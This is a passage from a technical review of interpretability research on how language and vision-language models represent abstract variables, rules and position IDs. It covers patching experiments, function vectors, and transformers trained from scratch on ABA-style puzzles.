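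The retrieval keys show a similar mixture, correlating at 0.50 with the variable pattern and 0.23 with the token pattern, again at positions where the variable and the position coincide. The retrieval queries are more informative. They correlate at only 0.06 with the token pattern, which is evidence against the reflexive pointer, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues described as aimed directly at the answer word. This evidence is not decisive because there are few matching pairs, and the model may use a weak reflexive pointer alongside the main one.

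### Position instead of the previous variable

The departure that changes the mechanism most is that the queries and keys of symbolic induction heads correlate more with position in the example than with the previous variable. The table gives these correlations, which Yang and colleagues measured at the third and fourth items under the rules AABA, ABCB and ABCC.

| Vector | Fit with the previous variable | Fit with position in the example |
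|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Keys | 0.29 | 0.73 |

The keys match the positional pattern at 0.73 and the previous-variable pattern at 0.29, but this gap understates the evidence for position because the two accounts make overlapping predictions. For instance, the third items under ABCB and ABCC both follow a B, so both accounts predict similar keys for them. If each rule supplies the same number of prompts, the two predicted patterns have a correlation of about 0.34. Keys that held only position would then be expected to match the previous-variable pattern at about 0.73 × 0.34, or 0.25. This is close to the measured 0.29, so the previous variable explains little beyond what position already does.

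A head that matches on position depends on the examples sharing a layout, since an extra item in one example would make "third item on the line" the wrong place to attend.

The label that the head collects may be a position, such as "first", rather than a variable, since the two coincide in the ABA puzzle. The rule AABA could distinguish them because its first, second and fourth items are all A. A variable should have the same representation at all three, while a position label should differ between the first and the second. Yang and colleagues report results on the four-item rules only for the queries and keys of symbolic induction heads, so their data don't test this.

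### The decoder and the leftover token identity

The similarity plots for the outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads contain faint diagonal bands, which come from pairs of prompts with the same tokens. The outputs therefore contain some information about the tokens, although they depend mostly on the variable. In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues concluded from this that the model probably implements the mechanism only approximately.

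A vector can contain token information and still represent the variable fully independently of the token, provided that the two lie in different directions. Suppose a head outputs three numbers, where the first is 1 for A and −1 for B, and the other two vary with the token. Two outputs for A with different tokens won't be perfectly similar, but the first number alone always identifies the variable.

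Yang and colleagues looked for such a direction by training a linear decoder, which guesses A or B from a weighted sum of the vector's entries. They made 500 prompts for each rule, no two of which shared a token, and used 200 per rule for training, 100 for validation and 200 for testing. The decoder was right on 98.63 percent of the symbol abstraction outputs and 98.10 percent of the symbolic induction outputs, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

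Every test token was new to the decoder, so it could not have succeeded by associating particular tokens with A or B. The second version of the paper, which reports this result, leaves open whether the model implements symbolic processes precisely or approximately. The decoder's success also doesn't show which signal it read, since a linear decoder could read "first" and "second" as easily as A and B.

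It also doesn't show that the next stage reads only the token-independent part. The retrieval queries are some evidence that it does, because they are at the same "^" where the symbolic induction heads write and fit the variable pattern far better than the token pattern. But patching replaces a head's whole output, including the token part, so it can't show which part caused the effect.

A more direct test is to copy a head's output between prompts that share a rule but no tokens. If only the variable matters, the copied output should work as well as one from a prompt with the same tokens. Wessel did this with symbolic induction heads, copying their outputs from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one example. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on ABA prompts.

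| Model | No patch | Patch from a prompt with the same tokens | Patch from a prompt with other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5 | 70.5 | 54.0 |
| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0 | 82.5 | 56.0 |

In Llama, the tokens made no difference. A patch from a prompt with other tokens gave only 69 percent of the improvement in Gemma and 52 percent in Qwen. The leftover token information therefore has some effect on the answer in those two models, and may be one source of the content effects seen in behaviour.

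This doesn't necessarily mean that the variable is represented imprecisely. In Qwen, one of the five strongest symbolic induction heads is also the strongest retrieval head, so some of the patched outputs may have carried the answer token along with the rule. The answer token would help only when the two prompts used the same tokens. All of these models are much smaller than the 70B model in which Yang and colleagues measured the bands, and nobody has reported the same transfer in that model.

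### Standard induction heads

Yang and colleagues also tested whether their symbolic induction heads were just standard induction heads. They ran the prefix-matching test on a repeated random sequence of 50 tokens and scored each head by its average attention weight on the matching positions. These scores had a correlation of only 0.11 with the symbolic induction scores.

One test records attention and the other measures an effect on the answer, but if the same heads did both jobs, heads that scored high on one test would also tend to score high on the other, and they don't. This fits the finding that symbolic induction heads match on position. The two kinds of head could still share an origin, because earlier work on 12 models found that many heads that produce function vectors start out as induction heads during training.

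### Function vectors

The closer relatives are the heads that produce function vectors. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) discovered these in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* while studying how models learn from examples to do tasks such as giving a word's antonym, naming a country's capital or translating an English word into French.

To find the heads responsible, they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that an antonym prompt might pair "hot" with "small" and "big" with "cold". The examples then no longer show the task. They replaced one head's output at the last position with its average output on unshuffled prompts for the same task and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose:

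effect of a head = probability of the right answer with the replacement − probability without it

They averaged this effect over tasks and prompts and kept the heads with the largest averages, 10 of the 448 in the model GPT-J and 100 in Llama 2 70B. A task's function vector is the sum of those heads' outputs:

function vector for a task = sum, over the chosen heads, of each head's average output on prompts for that task

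Adding this vector to a prompt without examples often makes the model perform the task. The heads that produce it are mostly in the early-middle layers and attend to the answers in the examples. Symbolic induction heads are also in the middle layers and attend to the same positions, because the third item on a complete line is that example's answer.

Yang and colleagues used this effect as their function vector score, which correlated at 0.86 with their symbolic induction score. The first version of the paper gave 0.82, the figure Wessel quotes. Yang and colleagues conclude that the output of symbolic induction heads can be thought of as a function vector, and that models may build function vectors by induction over variables.

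The high correlation also has a less interesting explanation. Both scores come from patching a head's output at the final "^" in the same kind of puzzle, and both measure how far the patch moves the answer toward a rule. Any head that carries information about the rule to that position, in whatever form, should score high on both.

Todd and colleagues averaged over many tasks, whereas Yang and colleagues averaged over 50 prompts each for ABA and ABB, so the 0.86 applies to the heads that produce function vectors for these two rules. It doesn't show that the heads behind antonyms or translation perform symbolic induction, and the lower correlations between tasks in the patching experiments suggest that different tasks use somewhat different heads.

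Yang and colleagues recomputed the function vector score, patching at the third item of each example instead of the final "^".

| Function vector score measured at | Correlation with symbol abstraction score | Correlation with symbolic induction score |
|---|---|---|
| Third item of each example | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Final "^" | 0.06 | 0.86 |

They infer that symbol abstraction heads compute something like a function vector for each example, and that symbolic induction heads then combine these vectors into one. The original work on function vectors left out the first step because it looked only at the last position. The correlation of 0.47 is moderate, so other heads probably also contribute to the function vector at the third item.

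### Function vectors that change with the format

If symbolic induction heads produce function vectors, the limits of function vectors should apply to these heads too. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested whether function vectors stay the same when the form of a prompt changes. They used seven relations between words, such as antonym, synonym, and cause and effect. They presented each relation as open-ended questions in English and in another language, and as multiple-choice questions in English. They tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

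The function vectors depended on the prompt format. In Llama 3.1 70B, prompts in the same format produced very similar vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90, while vectors for the same relation in open-ended and multiple-choice form were almost at right angles. The format also changed the vectors' effect on the model's output. Opiełka and colleagues added antonym vectors to a prompt that mixed antonym pairs with English-to-French translations and ended with "salty". A vector from English open-ended prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One from French prompts favoured the beginnings of French words, and one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

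They then used representational similarity analysis to select heads whose outputs did group by relation, rather than to describe heads already selected by patching. The summed outputs of these heads, which they call concept vectors, raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format they came from. These heads were in similar layers to the heads behind function vectors, but almost none were the same. In Llama 3.1 70B, the top 50 heads of each kind had one in common.

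These results are compatible with the evidence that the ABA heads are invariant to tokens, because the two studies changed different things. Yang and colleagues varied the tokens but kept the layout fixed, with the same "^" signs and line breaks. Opiełka and colleagues varied the layout or the language. A head can ignore which tokens fill the slots and still depend heavily on how the slots are laid out. Symbolic induction heads would be expected to behave this way because they match by position.

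Small changes of layout seem to matter less. Todd and colleagues found that a function vector from one template still worked, though somewhat less well on average, in 20 others that differed only in their prefixes and separators. This is compatible with the right angles, because Todd and colleagues tested how a vector works in a new setting, whereas the right angles come from comparing vectors extracted in different settings.

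The results limit how general the variable can be. A variable in algebra is the same in a textbook as on a blackboard. If the representation of A is nearly unrelated in a multiple-choice version of the puzzle, it is closer to "A in this kind of list" than to A. Nobody has tested this directly, because the seven relations didn't include ABA or ABB. Repeating the similarity analysis with the same rules in several layouts would be a simple test.

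Opiełka and colleagues apply Yang and colleagues' two requirements for symbols, invariance and indirection, and argue that concept vectors meet both while function vectors store content directly. On that view, the heads that drive the answer are not the most symbol-like in the model. Concept vectors have only a weak causal role, though, since they strengthened a relation already present in the prompt but had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples. Yang and colleagues analysed the representations only of heads that had passed the patching test, so we can't tell from their data whether the model also contains more abstract versions of A and B that contribute little to its answers.

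## Later interventions: changing the number of examples, and images

The 70B model in the main experiments by Yang and colleagues already solved 95 percent of the puzzles, so those experiments couldn't show the mechanism in a model that was still failing. Smaller models fail with one example and succeed with ten. Their weights are the same in both cases, so the extra examples must change how the model processes the prompt. Wessel tracked the three kinds of head in Gemma 2-2B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B on prompts with zero to ten examples.

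Wessel found that mostly the same heads were responsible as the number of examples grew, but the size of their effect changed. There was little evidence that new heads joined in, that a whole stage switched on at some point, or that the model replaced its early heads with a different set.

### Scores that grow with the number of examples

With one example, Gemma solved 17 percent of ABA puzzles, Qwen 27 percent and Llama 60 percent. Gemma reached 93 percent with four examples and 99 percent with ten. Scores can fall below 50 percent because a model's top prediction can be any token in its vocabulary, and with few examples it is often neither of the two items in the last line.

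With one example, all three models did better on ABB, at 57 percent for Gemma, 67 for Llama and 55 for Qwen. An ordinary induction head that matched on the separator would also favour the ABB answer, so part of this success may not come from learning the rule.

The table follows the head of each kind that scored highest with ten examples. The numbers are causal mediation scores, averaged over both rules.

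| Model | Head type | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | symbol abstraction | 0.50 | 1.05 | 1.73 | 2.07 |
| Gemma 2-2B | symbolic induction | 1.40 | 2.73 | 5.78 | 9.02 |
| Gemma 2-2B | retrieval | 0.82 | 2.48 | 3.94 | 6.73 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | symbol abstraction | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.86 | 1.30 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | symbolic induction | 1.47 | 2.55 | 4.60 | 6.39 |
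| Llama 3.1-8B | retrieval | 2.58 | 3.75 | 5.42 | 7.47 |
| Qwen 3-4B | symbol abstraction | 0.25 | 0.93 | 1.23 | 1.12 |
| Qwen 3-4B | symbolic induction | 2.20 | 3.51 | 2.59 | 1.67 |
| Qwen 3-4B | retrieval | 1.19 | 2.18 | 3.26 | 3.69 |

Scores in Gemma and Llama grow steadily at every stage. The eightfold increase that Wessel highlights applies only to Gemma's strongest symbolic induction head on ABB, whose score rose from 0.9 to 7.4. Qwen fits this pattern less well. Its strongest symbolic induction head peaked with two examples and scored lower with ten than with one, perhaps because the effect spread over more heads.

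In Gemma, four of the five highest-scoring symbolic induction heads stayed in the top five at every number of examples, as did three symbol abstraction heads and three retrieval heads. If the rankings were random, two lists of five drawn from Gemma's 208 heads would share 0.12 heads on average. Llama's rankings were just as stable. In Qwen, only one symbol abstraction head and one symbolic induction head stayed in the top five throughout, though about half of each top ten stayed in the top ten. Wessel attributes this to reshuffling among the leading heads.

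A higher score with more examples doesn't necessarily mean that a head is doing anything new. For symbol abstraction heads, the test patches the third item of every example at once, so with ten examples it replaces ten outputs instead of one, which should raise the score somewhat by itself. Symbolic induction heads write only at the final "^", but they collect labels from the third items, and having more of those can strengthen the result. Suppose a head gives each third item one unit of attention and the token at the start of the text nine units, before the weights are normalized to sum to one. The third items then receive 1/10 of the attention with one example and 10/19 with ten, about five times as much, even though the labels and the heads involved are the same. Wessel measured the heads' effects, not their attention, so this is only one possible explanation.

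The scores also come only from prompt pairs that the model answered correctly, which are a minority for Gemma with one example. They show which heads matter when the model succeeds, but not whether the same heads could have produced the right answer on the prompts it got wrong.

### Transplants from ten-example prompts

To test that, Wessel copied head outputs from prompts with ten examples (donors) into prompts with one example or none (targets). Each one-example target used the last example and the unfinished line of its donor. Each target without examples was just an unfinished line, such as "ks ^ ixe ^", which fits both the ABA and ABB rules. Wessel therefore gave it one donor for each rule and counted how often the model followed the donor's rule.

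The table gives Gemma's results as percentages of 200 prompts per rule. A dash means that symbol abstraction heads had no third item to write to.

| Heads patched | ABA, no examples | ABA, one example | ABB, no examples | ABB, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 16.5 | 7.5 | 57.0 |
| Symbol abstraction | – | 19.5 | – | 57.5 |
| Symbolic induction | 31.0 | 70.5 | 41.5 | 84.0 |
| Symbolic induction, donor with other tokens | 23.0 | 54.0 | 36.5 | 78.0 |
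| Retrieval | 17.5 | 67.0 | 42.5 | 81.5 |
| All kinds | 56.0 | 87.5 | 72.5 | 93.0 |
| Random heads | 0.5 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 47.0 |

Patching all the significant heads raised ABA accuracy from 17 to 88 percent with one example and from 1 to 56 percent with none. The intervention with no examples patched only 16 heads, seven symbolic induction heads and nine retrieval heads. Patching an equal number of heads from outside the circuit did not improve accuracy.

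These headline figures have a weakness, because the donor ends with the same line as the target. Its retrieval heads have already fetched the answer, so copying their outputs may simply copy the answer. Wessel argues that this can't explain the whole effect, since retrieval heads alone brought ABA accuracy only to 67 percent with one example and 18 percent with none. This shows that the other heads add something, but the improvement from 17 to 67 percent is large, and some of it probably comes from copying the answer token.

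The row for donors with other tokens avoids this problem. These donors follow the same rule but share no tokens with the target, so their heads can't supply "ks". In the measurements of token identity, which used one example, these transplants worked fully in Llama and partly in Gemma and Qwen. The same was true without examples. Llama followed the ABA rule on 39 percent of prompts with a donor that had other tokens and 36 percent with one that had the same tokens, compared with 3 percent unpatched. In Gemma, the unrelated donor gave 73 percent of the matching donor's improvement. Qwen barely responded to either donor on ABA, and on ABB the unrelated donor gave 49 percent of the matching donor's improvement.

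This is better evidence for the last two stages than the original patching, because the target contains no information about the rule and the donor doesn't contain the answer. If Llama then produces "ks", the transplanted outputs must have specified which item to fetch, and the later layers must have fetched it from the target's own line. Like the original patching, though, the transplant doesn't distinguish "A" from "the first item".

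The transplants of symbol abstraction heads are harder to explain. They had almost no effect in Gemma, where the three stages are clearest, but they raised ABA accuracy from 59.5 to 82 percent in Llama and from 27 to 57 percent in Qwen. The example has the same tokens in target and donor, so a head that only compared the items on that line would produce the same label in both. In Llama and Qwen, the nine earlier examples must have improved the label on the tenth.

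Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, found this kind of influence directly in Gemma-2 2B, on tasks such as naming a country's capital. They cut a link between two positions by replacing the information that flows along it with information from a prompt of random words. First they kept only the links from each example's question to its answer and from all the answers to the final position. The model kept at least 85 percent of its accuracy on three of five tasks, including copying a word, but less than 60 percent on capitalising a word and naming a capital. With ten examples in the prompt, restoring links from earlier examples to later ones brought every task to at least 90 percent.

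The ABA puzzle also ends in copying, which may be why better labels don't help Gemma there. Elsewhere, extra examples seem to both add votes at the final position and make the later votes more reliable. The toy heads described earlier don't capture the second effect because they treat each line separately.

### Injecting a function vector

Yang and colleagues had found, from a correlation between scores, that the heads behind function vectors are largely the symbolic induction heads. Function vectors are summed head outputs that make a model perform a task. Wessel tested this link causally in Gemma by building one vector per rule from the 29 heads that were significant with ten examples. Each vector averages over many prompts, which removes most token-specific information. Wessel then multiplied the vector by 25 and added it to the residual stream at layer 12 of prompts without examples.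 Some runs also removed one kind of head.

| Condition | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| Vector | 86.0 | 88.5 |
| Vector, symbolic induction heads removed | 65.0 | 89.0 |
| Vector, retrieval heads removed | 13.0 | 28.5 |
| Random vector of the same length | 0.0 | 0.5 |

The vector alone raised Gemma's accuracy on ABA from 1 to 86 percent. Without retrieval heads, accuracy fell to 13 percent, so the model needs those heads to turn the vector into a token. Wessel didn't report a run that removed an equal number of other heads, but the runs without symbolic induction heads are a partial control, since they removed seven heads and lowered accuracy much less.

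If the vector replaces what symbolic induction heads produce, the model should no longer need those heads. It did not need them on ABB, but removing them on ABA lowered performance by 21 points. They therefore still contributed something on ABA, even though the prompt had no complete lines for them to attend to. They may have picked up the injected vector at the final "^" itself and amplified it. Wessel concludes that the vector can fully replace this stage for ABB and partly for ABA.

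The scaling factor of 25 makes these results harder to interpret. At its original size, the vector had almost no effect, with ABA accuracy of 2 percent at layer 12. Accuracy rose to 22 percent at five times that size, 55 percent at ten times and 86 percent at 25 times, then slipped to 84.5 percent at 50 times and fell to 21.5 percent at 100 times. The factor isn't an exact multiple of the heads' normal contribution, because Gemma 2 rescales each layer's attention output before adding it to the residual stream, and Wessel took the outputs before that step. Even so, the experiment shows that a strong push in this direction can steer the model, not that ten examples push it that way.

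Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, explain why the difference matters. They tested three common kinds of intervention, including the swaps that Feng and Steinhardt used to find binding IDs, and all three produced internal vectors outside the network's normal range. This can happen even without scaling. Suppose a network's vectors normally lie within a distance of 1 from (0, 0), as (1, 0) and (0, 1) do. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside that range at a distance of 1.41.

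Often this is harmless, because later layers aren't affected by the change in that direction. But it can also activate pathways that the network doesn't normally use, and these may produce exactly the behaviour that the experimenter predicted. Random vectors of the same length had no useful effect in Gemma, so the result depends on the vector's direction, not only its length. An unusual pathway could still respond to this direction only when the vector is very large. The transplants are safer evidence because they use each head's output at its ordinary strength, though they too combine outputs that would never occur together in a normal run.

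The vector also came from prompts with the same layout as the ones that received it. Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors change with the format of the prompt, so the rescue may not work when the same rule appears in a different format, such as a multiple-choice question.

### Whether the circuit is there before the examples

Wessel concludes that examples amplify a circuit that is already in the weights. In one sense this must be true, because a model's weights don't change while it reads a prompt. The informative claim is that the model uses the same heads at every number of examples, and that its later stages work as soon as something gives them a rule to apply. The transplants support this for symbolic induction and retrieval heads, but they can't test symbol abstraction heads in prompts without examples.

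Alternatively, the model might build a new procedure from the examples as it reads them. A related case suggests how easily a model can give that impression. When a model reads a long random walk through a graph, its representations of the tokens come to mirror the graph's layout, as if it had worked out a map. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation of how the model predicts the next step. Neighbours in the walk are always neighbours in the graph, so an induction head that repeats what followed a token earlier will always choose a valid step.

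The amplification account explains only part of the jump in accuracy. Even with every significant head patched, Gemma reached 88 percent with one example, 11 points below its score with ten. Wessel attributes the remaining gap to the early heads that patching between ABA and ABB misses.

Wessel's other stated limit is that the task is simple, amounting to a three-column table and a copying step. The scores also grew with more examples on letter-string analogies, where the answer isn't always a copy. The score of Gemma's strongest symbolic induction head rose from 0.81 with one example to 4.11 with ten. But Wessel ran that check only in Gemma and without transplants. Gemma also did so poorly on the predecessor rule that there were no usable prompt pairs for scoring retrieval heads with one example, and only four with two.

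### Position IDs in images

Vision-language models process images as well as text. They cut an image into small patches and place a vector for each patch in the same sequence as the words. A picture of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as a picture of a blue square and a red circle, so a model has to keep track of which colour goes with which shape. This is an old problem in the study of perception, and these models often fail at tasks that depend on it, such as counting objects.

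Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms*, looked for a symbol-like solution in seven models from the Qwen and LLaVA families. Declan Campbell and Taylor Webb also worked on the original ABA experiments, and the methods are similar, so the study extends that work rather than checking it independently. In the main task, a model sees an image of several coloured shapes and a caption that leaves one out. For an image with an orange triangle and a purple triangle, the caption might be "There is an orange triangle and a", and the model should continue with "purple".

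They propose that the model gives each object a position ID, an internal index that records where the object is, not what it looks like. Three kinds of head handle these IDs. The layers listed below are for Qwen2-VL.

| Head type | Layers | Where the head writes | Job | Nearest counterpart in the ABA puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID retrieval | 12–16 | words that describe an object | finds the object in the image and brings back its position ID | symbol abstraction |
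| ID selection | 18–19 | last token | chooses the ID of the object not yet described | symbolic induction |
| Feature retrieval | 20–27 | last token | uses the ID to fetch the object's colour and shape | retrieval |

To find ID selection heads, Assouel and colleagues paired an image with a copy in which the two objects had swapped places. The caption and the correct answer, "purple", stay the same, but the purple triangle moves. This follows the same logic as the rule pair in the text experiments. If a head carries a position, patching it should make the model take the colour from the wrong position and answer "orange", which is wrong for both images. To find feature retrieval heads, they changed only the colour of the missing object and checked whether the patched model answered with the new colour.

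In an earlier version of the work, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) tested whether the IDs steer attention in Qwen2-VL. Each image had four objects, and the model had to name the colour of one. For each pair of positions, they averaged the difference between the attention keys of the patches at one position and those at the other. They added this difference to one object's keys and subtracted it from another's, as Feng and Steinhardt had done with binding IDs. When they did this in layers 21 to 28, the model gave the other object's colour 93 to 99 percent of the time. The intervention worked much less well when they applied it only in earlier layers or in all layers at once.

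The IDs also worked outside the simple shapes. In realistic computer-generated scenes with two animals, Assouel and colleagues replaced the ID for the left position with the one for the right, or the reverse, and the answer changed as predicted more than 79 percent of the time for every kind of head in all seven models. They tried many strengths and numbers of heads and reported the best settings, so the reservation about the factor of 25 applies here too. In another test, they fixed the strength at 2 and inserted IDs measured on the caption task while the models answered questions such as which colour is directly left of a given object. Accuracy improved in all five models that had room to improve. Because the inserted ID marked the correct position, the gain shows that the two tasks share one code for position, not that the models had become better at reasoning about space.

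Position IDs also help explain some of the models' mistakes. Models confuse objects more often when the objects share features, and in such images the measured IDs were less distinct. Assouel and colleagues replaced the outputs of ID selection heads with those from images whose objects were all different. The table gives the percentage of correct descriptions.

| Model | Distinct objects | Objects that share features | Shared features, clean IDs |
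|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 70.3 | 27.5 | 32.1 |
| LLaVA 1.5 13B | 75.0 | 41.2 | 51.6 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL 3B | 91.2 | 69.0 | 80.1 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL 7B | 89.9 | 51.2 | 62.3 |

The clean IDs closed half of the gap in the smaller Qwen model and between a tenth and a third of it in the others. Blurred IDs therefore cause some of the errors, but the models still made many mistakes even with a clear signal for where to look. Some of these mistakes must arise later, perhaps when heads fetch features from the image.

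The image results most resemble the text results in how the models use pointers. In both, a head matches on content and passes on an index that doesn't contain that content, and a later head uses the index to fetch what the answer needs. The index is also relative in both. Assouel and colleagues placed groups of four objects at different corners of a larger grid, so that the centre square was sometimes the lower right of its group and sometimes the upper left. In the Qwen models, the index depended on an object's place within its group, much as an ABA label has to depend on the place within the line. The LLaVA models showed this less clearly.

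The parallel fails at the middle stage. A symbolic induction head has to infer a rule from examples and predict the next role, whereas an ID selection head only has to find the object that the caption hasn't mentioned. Assouel and colleagues therefore call theirs "a different circuit altogether". The image experiments give no new evidence that models extract abstract rules.

The image experiments show what a pointer looks like when it is clearly a position. Position IDs have an order, unlike variables in algebra. When Assouel and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL to list four objects in a regular grid, it always went from left to right and top to bottom. Swapping the IDs changed which object it named first every time. Nobody has run the matching test on the ABA heads to see whether their A comes before their B in the same sense.

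## Networks trained from scratch on abstract rules

The four GPT-2 models that Yang and colleagues tested did badly on the ABA puzzle and had almost no symbol abstraction heads. Researchers can't tell why by comparing finished models, because GPT-2 differs from its successors in size, training text and design. If they train networks from scratch, they can change either the data or the architecture and keep the other fixed. Li and Webb did this to find out what makes a network develop symbolic mechanisms. Taylor Webb also worked on the original experiments, so their results are not an independent check.

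### A five-token puzzle

Li and Webb reduced the puzzle to five tokens, without separators. The first three tokens are the example, and the last two are the unfinished line. An ABA prompt has the form "A1 B1 A1 A2 B2", and the answer is A2. An ABB prompt has the form "A1 B1 B1 A2 B2", and the answer is B2. Every prompt uses a new random set of four different tokens.

Their standard network has the same layout as the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers of 12 heads, but it starts from random weights and trains only on this puzzle. Once it had learned the task, patching identified three heads in its first layer. These heads attended to the matching token, and their outputs were similar for prompts that shared a rule, even when the prompts used different tokens, so they meet the criteria used to identify symbol abstraction heads in Llama.

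### Swapping the role

To compare many networks, Li and Webb needed a single number for how much a network relies on such a label. They recorded the residual stream at the third token, the first token that reveals the rule, and averaged it separately over 1,000 ABA prompts and 1,000 ABB prompts. They used the two averages as the vectors for A and B.

Both sets of prompts use the same pairs of tokens, each in both orders. The pair x and y gives "x y x" and "y x y" under ABA, and "x y y" and "y x x" under ABB. In each set, x and y each come third once, so the tokens contribute equally to both averages and the difference between them reflects only the rule.

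The intervention on an ABA prompt is then

new vector at the third token = old vector − average for A + average for B

The tokens in the prompt stay the same. If the rest of the network relies on the label, it should now answer as though the example had followed ABB. The flip rate is the share of 400 test prompts on which the network gives the answer the opposite rule would give. A network that chose at random between the last two tokens would give that answer half the time, so only rates well above 50 percent are clear evidence of a variable.

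The intervention may be too strong, because Li and Webb apply the swap after every layer at once and the residual stream carries each addition forward. A vector that moved from A to B after the first layer moves again after the second. By the last layer, it may have moved several times the normal distance between A and B, which raises the same doubt as the scaled-up function vector in Gemma.

### More varied data

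The researchers varied the training data in four ways. The table gives the flip rate at the two ends of each range.

| What varied | Least varied data | Flip rate (%) | Most varied data | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training prompts | 200 | near 0 | 100,000 or more | 100 |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0 | 500 tokens or more | close to 100 |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5 | 10 | 95 |
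| Tokens tied to one role | all | near 0 | none | 98 |

The networks trained on very few prompts scored low. They memorised those prompts and failed on new ones, so there is little reason to expect them to have a general representation. The other low scores are more surprising because those networks solved new prompts well. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two rules, a network generalised even though swapping its A and B vectors changed the answer only 5 percent of the time.

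Li and Webb attribute this to a solution based on simple statistics. A lookup table is one possibility. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens and two rules, the number of possible examples is

possible examples = 2 × *V* × (*V* − 1)

There are 4,900 possible examples with 50 tokens, 19,800 with 100 and 499,000 with 500. These networks trained on two million prompts, so each example appeared about 400, 100 and four times respectively. A network could memorise which rule each of 4,900 examples shows and do well on new prompts, because only the last two tokens would be new. Memorising gets much harder between 100 and 500 tokens, which is where the flip rate rises.

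The two-rule network was trained on three-item patterns, while the ten-rule network was trained on five-item patterns such as ABABA, ABCBB and AABBA. Three of the ten rules involve a third variable, which greatly increases the number of possible examples. The comparison therefore supports the general claim about diversity but doesn't isolate the effect of having more rules.

In the last row, some tokens appeared only as A or only as B during training. Networks solved new prompts that kept these roles almost perfectly at every level of this bias, though the flip rate fell as the bias increased. But Li and Webb measured the flip rates on prompts that reversed the roles, and the most biased networks often failed on these without any intervention. A low flip rate could mean that a network has no variable, or that it answers these prompts wrongly for other reasons.

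Flip rates from different rows are also hard to compare. The 98 percent for unbiased tokens and the 5 percent for two rules both come from networks trained only on ABA and ABB. The biased-token experiments used five million training prompts and vocabularies of up to 20,000 tokens. The flip rate depends strongly on the stage of training.

Vocabulary size also determined whether networks passed the reversed-role test. With 100 tokens, networks trained on fully biased data, in which no token ever changed roles, failed it. With 10,000 tokens, they passed at every level of bias, even though the fully biased data did not penalise the shortcut of learning each token's role. Presumably comparing tokens was easier than learning 10,000 separate roles.

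### Variables that appear late

The networks with 50 and 100 tokens eventually developed high flip rates when Li and Webb kept training them long after the networks had solved the task. This resembles grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and starts to generalise much later, often abruptly. These networks, however, had already generalised to new prompts of the same kind before their internal representation changed, so their accuracy gave no sign of the change.

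A much smaller network had two layers with two heads each and about half a million parameters, compared with 86 million in the standard network. On the 50-token vocabulary, its flip rate was 96 percent when its accuracy first converged, whereas the standard network's was zero. The standard network solved the task much sooner, but its flip rate rose only after about 6.5 times as much training. Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacked the capacity for the statistical solution and so had to learn the symbolic one.

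A smaller network learned a variable directly on this task, which complicates the suggestion by Yang and colleagues that the mechanism appears only above a certain model size. The result doesn't settle why GPT-2 failed, because GPT-2 learned from ordinary text, where many other patterns compete for the model's capacity.

Networks can also develop quite different mechanisms on other tasks. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained transformers on a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which each item depends only on the one before. Some networks memorised the chains, while others learned to infer an unfamiliar chain from the prompt. Different subcircuits carried out these strategies, and Gibson and colleagues identified conditions that favour some mechanisms over others.

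### Changing the architecture

Three features of a transformer look useful for handling symbols. It applies the same weights at every position, so a token is processed the same way wherever it occurs. It computes queries, keys and values separately, so a head can match on one property and return another. It also compares tokens with dot products, which measure similarity directly. Li and Webb removed these features one at a time, always with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens.

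Networks with separate MLP weights for each position reached a flip rate of 100 percent, and so did networks that used one vector as query, key and value. Replacing the dot product with a small learned network gave an average of about 90 percent, with more variation between runs.

They then removed attention altogether. Their plain multilayer perceptron joins the vectors of all the positions into one list of 1,024 numbers and passes it through four blocks of ordinary layers. It reached a flip rate of 100 percent in all five runs, but needed about 40,000 training steps to reach its best accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. It responded to biased tokens and vocabulary size in much the same way as the transformer.

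In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) studied tasks such as labelling "AA" and "BB" as same and "AB" as different, then tested networks on symbols absent from training. They proved that a sufficiently wide one-layer transformer learns such tasks from enough varied data, but that a multilayer perceptron does not, however much data it is trained on.

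The proof for the perceptron relies on a symmetry. Suppose each symbol has its own input unit at each position, and C and D never occur in training. The units for C and D in the second position have interchangeable random starting weights. Swapping them can't change the network's average output over many training runs, so that average is the same for "CC" and "CD".

Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, argue that this result depends on an unusual input format. Networks used in practice convert each symbol into a vector and use the same vector at every position. Swapping C for D then changes both positions, which turns "CC" into "DD" and never into "CD", so the proof no longer applies. They trained a perceptron of this kind on half of a set of symbols and tested it on the other half. It did substantially better than chance with more than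 about 500 symbols in the set, and was close to perfect above about 4,000. Geiger and colleagues had made their equality networks work in a similar way, by giving every item a random vector.

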